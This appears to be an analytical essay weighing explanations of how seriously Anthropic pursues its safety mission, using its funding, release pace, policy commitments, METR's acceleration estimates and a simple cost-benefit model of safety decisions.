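One explanation is that the mission is peripheral. People who hold this view think safety gives way whenever it would lose the company a lot of money or its place among the leading developers, so everyone should treat Anthropic like any other company racing to build better models. They can think this without believing that Anthropic's leaders are lying. Their best evidence is the dropped pause commitment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive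 growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If this view is right, we would expect Anthropic to differ from its rivals where that costs little money or helps its image, and to weaken its promises before they become expensive.

Anthropic's own explanation is almost the reverse. It says the mission is core and requires a place at the frontier. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it gave four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models:

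1. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training using written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other.
3. Researchers have to see how risks and safety methods change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from experiments on large models.

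Anthropic added that paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of the research involves looking inside a model and retraining it. It also guessed that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Anyone who accepted both points in 2023 should have expected a safety-focused company to raise very large sums. On this frontier view, Anthropic carries out its mission by raising money and releasing models frequently.

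The company has since given reasons that go beyond research. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the "race to the top" is also meant to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. The forum user kouteiheika quotes a passage, apparently Anthropic's, that describes the strategy as "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

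A third possibility is that Anthropic's leaders are sincere but competition determines the company's core choices. Amodei came close to saying this on the day of the listing, when he called the pull between safety and advancing AI one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". On this view, a developer that might hold back its models for any reason beyond legal liability would lose investors, chips and staff to one that wouldn't. Developers that choose to go slowly also drop out of the leading group, so a comparison of frontier developers includes only those that kept up. A sincere company in this position should support rules that slow everyone, and slow down itself when it can do so without losing its place.

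The last explanation is that scorecards count documents, and Anthropic writes a lot of them. If this measurement explanation is right, Anthropic's lead should shrink when graders look at what companies do, and when rivals start writing the same documents. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so having one no longer distinguishes it. This explanation can be true alongside any of the others because it doesn't depend on the companies' motives. It accounts for part of Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index, but it can't account for release dates, share sales or the loss of the Pentagon's business, because the evidence for those doesn't come from scorecards.

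### Two objections to the frontier view

Critics object that the frontier view can excuse anything. If the mission requires a place at the frontier, a quicker release, a larger funding round and money from an authoritarian government all serve it. Outsiders can't distinguish a company with this mission from one that simply wants to win. Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, that the document never discusses incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and Matuschak thinks the claim that they would resist needs a much longer defence.

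Those incentives have grown a lot since 2023. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The figure has probably fallen since, because Anthropic's market value dropped from about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by late November, according to Nolan. But employees with this much stock have a personal reason to dislike a long delay, whatever they think about safety.

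A defender can reply that the 2023 argument ruled some things out. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

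Anthropic also described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and developers must not build it. In that case, Anthropic promised to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". If the situation were nearly that bad, it might work to halt AI progress while safety research continued. It would act as though either of these last two cases might be real until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

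These limits make the argument testable in principle, but they were loose because Anthropic didn't say how to decide which scenario applied. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Some employees have since said this was a priority at the time but never an explicit policy. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier.

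The four research reasons justify access to very capable models, but not being first or selling the models as fast as possible, because a company a few months behind could run nearly all of the same experiments. Anthropic needs its later reasons about revenue and influence to defend leading the field. Those reasons are respectable, but they rule out very little because almost any commercial success adds to a company's influence. The objection therefore succeeds against the broad version of the frontier view and mostly fails against the narrow version from 2023.

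As evidence that Anthropic has sounded the alarm, its defenders can point to public and specific statements, namely Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down and the warnings in the prospectus. But Anthropic kept training new models while it issued them. A company alarmed about the industry might do that, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that its own work was part of the danger.

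The other objection is that an additional competitor speeds up the race. Each developer has one more rival, which gives it a reason to cut testing short, and successful products attract more money to the field. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own.

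Part of the reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI and would probably have sped up OpenAI if they had stayed. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would not have stopped Anthropic. He allows that backers known for caring about safety may have helped it recruit. These points reduce Anthropic's responsibility for the race but don't remove it, because adding a strong company still makes the field more competitive.

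The rest of the reply is that Anthropic improves safety by more than it speeds up AI. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 60 months without Anthropic and in 48 months with it. Without Anthropic, researchers complete one unit of safety work a month, or 60 units before dangerous AI arrives. With Anthropic, they must complete 1.25 units a month to reach the same total. If they manage 1.2, they finish 57.6 units, and the world is less prepared even though safety research is faster.

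Anthropic stated a similar aim in 2023, saying it wanted to "differentially accelerate" safety work. Nobody has measured whether it has done so. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before covers only capabilities. If AI helps safety researchers just as much, safety work might keep pace with capabilities. But safety research may be harder to speed up, because many of its questions lack the clear right answers that make a task well specified.

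### Why pace and fundraising can't decide

The peripheral, frontier and competition views all predict an ordinary release pace and a lot of fundraising, yet most arguments about Anthropic's mission begin with its release dates or the size of its funding rounds. The table leaves out the measurement view, which makes no prediction about most of these events.

| Observation | Peripheral view | Frontier view | Competition view |
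|---|---|---|---|
| Releases about as often as rivals | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Very large funding rounds | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Slows down alone while rivals are level | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Slows down when clearly ahead | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Supports strict rules for everyone | Unlikely if the rules would hurt | Likely | Likely |
| Gives up valuable business at real risk | Unlikely | Possible | Possible if the company would survive |

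Suppose someone starts by giving each of the three views an equal chance of being right. If an ordinary release pace is 90 percent likely under each view, then observing that pace leaves all three chances unchanged, as would ten more years of ordinary releases.

A risky refusal is more informative. If it has a 10 percent chance on the peripheral view, 40 percent on the frontier view and 30 percent on the competition view, the same person should put the three views at 12.5, 50 and 37.5 percent after seeing one. These numbers are invented, and different ones would give different results. But anyone who thinks ordinary releases are equally likely on all three views should ignore release dates when choosing between them.

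The frontier and competition views are particularly hard to separate because Anthropic's leaders have argued for both. On the frontier view, the company chose its pace as a means to an end, while on the competition view it would prefer a slower pace but pressure from competitors rules one out. The two might be easier to tell apart if a government laboratory or a rival gave independent safety researchers full access to its strongest models, including the ability to retrain them. The original research case for Anthropic's own frontier models would then weaken, and a company that held the narrow frontier view should feel free to move more slowly, while the pressure from competitors would not change.

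### A small model of costs

It can be shown with a simple model that a company can care about safety and still act on it unevenly. Much of the case for the peripheral view rests on the opposite assumption, that if Anthropic cared about safety, it would care when billions are at stake as well as when it is writing a report.

Suppose a company takes a safety step only when

w × b > c

where b is the step's safety benefit in points, c is its cost in millions of dollars, and w is the weight the company gives to safety, meaning how many millions it would give up for one point. Company A has a weight of 5 and its rival, company B, has a weight of 1. All of the figures are invented.

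| Step | Benefit | Cost | Cost per point | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a long risk report | 10 | 20 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Refuse a government contract | 50 | 200 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Delay a flagship by three months | 200 | 3,000 | 15 | No | No |
| Turn down a large investor | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | No | No |

Company A refuses the contract because 5 times 50 is 250, which is more than the cost of 200. It releases the model on time because the same calculation for the delay gives 1,000, well below the cost of 3,000. Although company A cares five times as much about safety as company B does and applies the same rule to every decision, it behaves exactly like company B on the two most expensive steps. Both companies also take the cheapest step, which may be why the leading developers scored so similarly on their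 White House commitments.

An observer who saw only the yes and no answers could still put bounds on each company's weight. The most expensive step company A took, per point of benefit, was refusing the contract at 4 million per point, so its weight must be more than 4. The cheapest step it declined was delaying the flagship at 15 million per point, so its weight must be less than 15. Company B's answers put its weight between 0.5 and 2. The two ranges don't overlap, so the observer can be sure that company A cares more, without knowing exactly how much either company cares.

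A company that gave safety no weight would take none of these steps, since each requires some sacrifice. Uneven conduct therefore shows only that a company gives safety limited weight, as almost every company and person does.

In the model, a company refuses to slow down whenever w × b is smaller than c, and the views disagree about why that happens. On the peripheral view, w is small. On the frontier view, b is small or negative, because a lone pause would give the lead to less careful developers. On the competition view, c is very large. An outsider who sees only that the company kept going can't tell which of the three explains its decision.

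This makes it very hard to find a real upper bound on the weight Anthropic gives safety. Someone who thinks a pause would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe will take Anthropic's refusal to promise one as a sign that it gives safety little weight. But if a lone pause makes the world more dangerous, b is negative and no weight on safety would justify pausing, so we can't infer from the refusal how much Anthropic cares about safety.

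Anthropic's own policy contains a rule rather like the model. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises a "significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own, if it can do so at no greater cost than the rival. It adds that it won't necessarily delay an AI model to do this. In the model, even a company that gives safety a high weight would take cost into account, so the cost condition is consistent with a strong safety mission, though a critic could say it shows that the mission gives way once safety becomes costly.

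The model fails in several situations, most importantly when the reputation a company gains by refusing a contract makes up for the money it loses. Suppose company A refuses the 200 million contract and gets 250 million of business from admiring customers, for a net gain of 50 million. A company that cared nothing about safety would also refuse if it expected this gain, so the lower bound of 4 holds only if the new business surprised company A. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms gives some lower bound above zero, though nobody can put a number on it without a unit for safety.

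Companies refuse some work without weighing it against revenue. For example, a company that regards mass surveillance as a violation of rights may refuse to assist with it whatever the payment, and someone using the model would wrongly infer that the company gives a very high weight to every kind of safety. The weight a company gives safety can also change as it grows, so a decision from 2022 is weak evidence about its weight in 2026.

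People within a company can also give its safety mission different weight. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model. The Trust's opponents could even dissolve it if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agreed. Outsiders would then see how much weight the winning side gave the mission.

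### What evidence could decide

Better evidence would come from the conditions a company sets in advance for stopping, refusals that require it to give up a great deal, and how it behaves when it is ahead of its competitors.

A condition set in advance is useful because its author doesn't know when it will apply. The speed of AI research in 2026 is an example. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company that had promised to stop if that speed doubled might have expected not to have to act on the promise for years.

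Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to such a condition, but crossing it doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has done so. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

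The public statement wasn't false, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was. This is the strongest support for the measurement view in the evidence on Anthropic, because the document differed from what Anthropic knew on the point that mattered. Anthropic had warned in its February policy updates that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

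A good condition would therefore name a measurement, have an outsider make it, and state what happens if rivals carry on. The last part matters because older commitments to delay "if needed" left it unclear. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over whether those commitments had meant delaying even if rivals carried on, and one thought it would be odd if the phrase had silently excluded that case. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't distinguish Anthropic from the others.

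A company's failure to set a strict condition for stopping is weaker evidence that its mission is peripheral than it looks. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. A sincere company could agree with him and set no strict condition. But if Anthropic set one and stopped when it was met, while a rival continued, it would be very hard to maintain that Anthropic's mission is peripheral.

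A refusal is informative when the company expected to lose a lot by it, could easily have said yes and stood to gain little in reputation. The Pentagon refusal meets the first two conditions more clearly than the third, because Anthropic made it in public. A private refusal that came to light later would be better evidence. If Anthropic turned down a large customer over safety and an embedded evaluator disclosed it a year afterwards, publicity could hardly have been the motive. No such refusal is on record, perhaps because there have been none, or perhaps because nobody outside the company was in a position to see one.

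Conduct when ahead is the most promising of the three, because a leader can slow down without letting a competitor take the frontier. The frontier and competition views both imply that Anthropic should use a lead for safety, while the peripheral view implies that it should use the lead for sales. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 fits the first two views well. Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, but it was a small company with no product business to protect, and it could not have known how popular a chatbot would be.

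The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. METR identified three unreleased models at Anthropic, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Keeping them private doesn't clearly show restraint, because staff were using Anthropic's unreleased models to develop AI faster. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop this acceleration. Outsiders can't check this closely because of the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also can't tell whether Anthropic was ahead, since that depends on what its rivals were keeping private.

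Amodei claims that Anthropic is already holding back. The Los Angeles Times reports that he told CNBC AI now lets developers who used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and that Anthropic had in effect chosen 90 and was using the difference to build models in the right way. On his scale, METR's central estimate of a doubled pace would be 120 miles an hour, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times would be 78 to 180, so his figure of 90 is within the range but below the central estimate. The comparison is loose because his speeds were an illustration, not a measurement. But even by his account, Anthropic is moving 50% faster than before, so "pacing" here means speeding up by less than it could.

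Anthropic's November pause on general releases and its six-week training delay may be a better test. A pause that ends as soon as a rival catches up would fit the frontier and competition views. It would also fit the peripheral view if Anthropic's lead meant it lost little by waiting. If Anthropic kept waiting after a rival released a better model and started taking its customers, only a high weight on safety would easily explain it.
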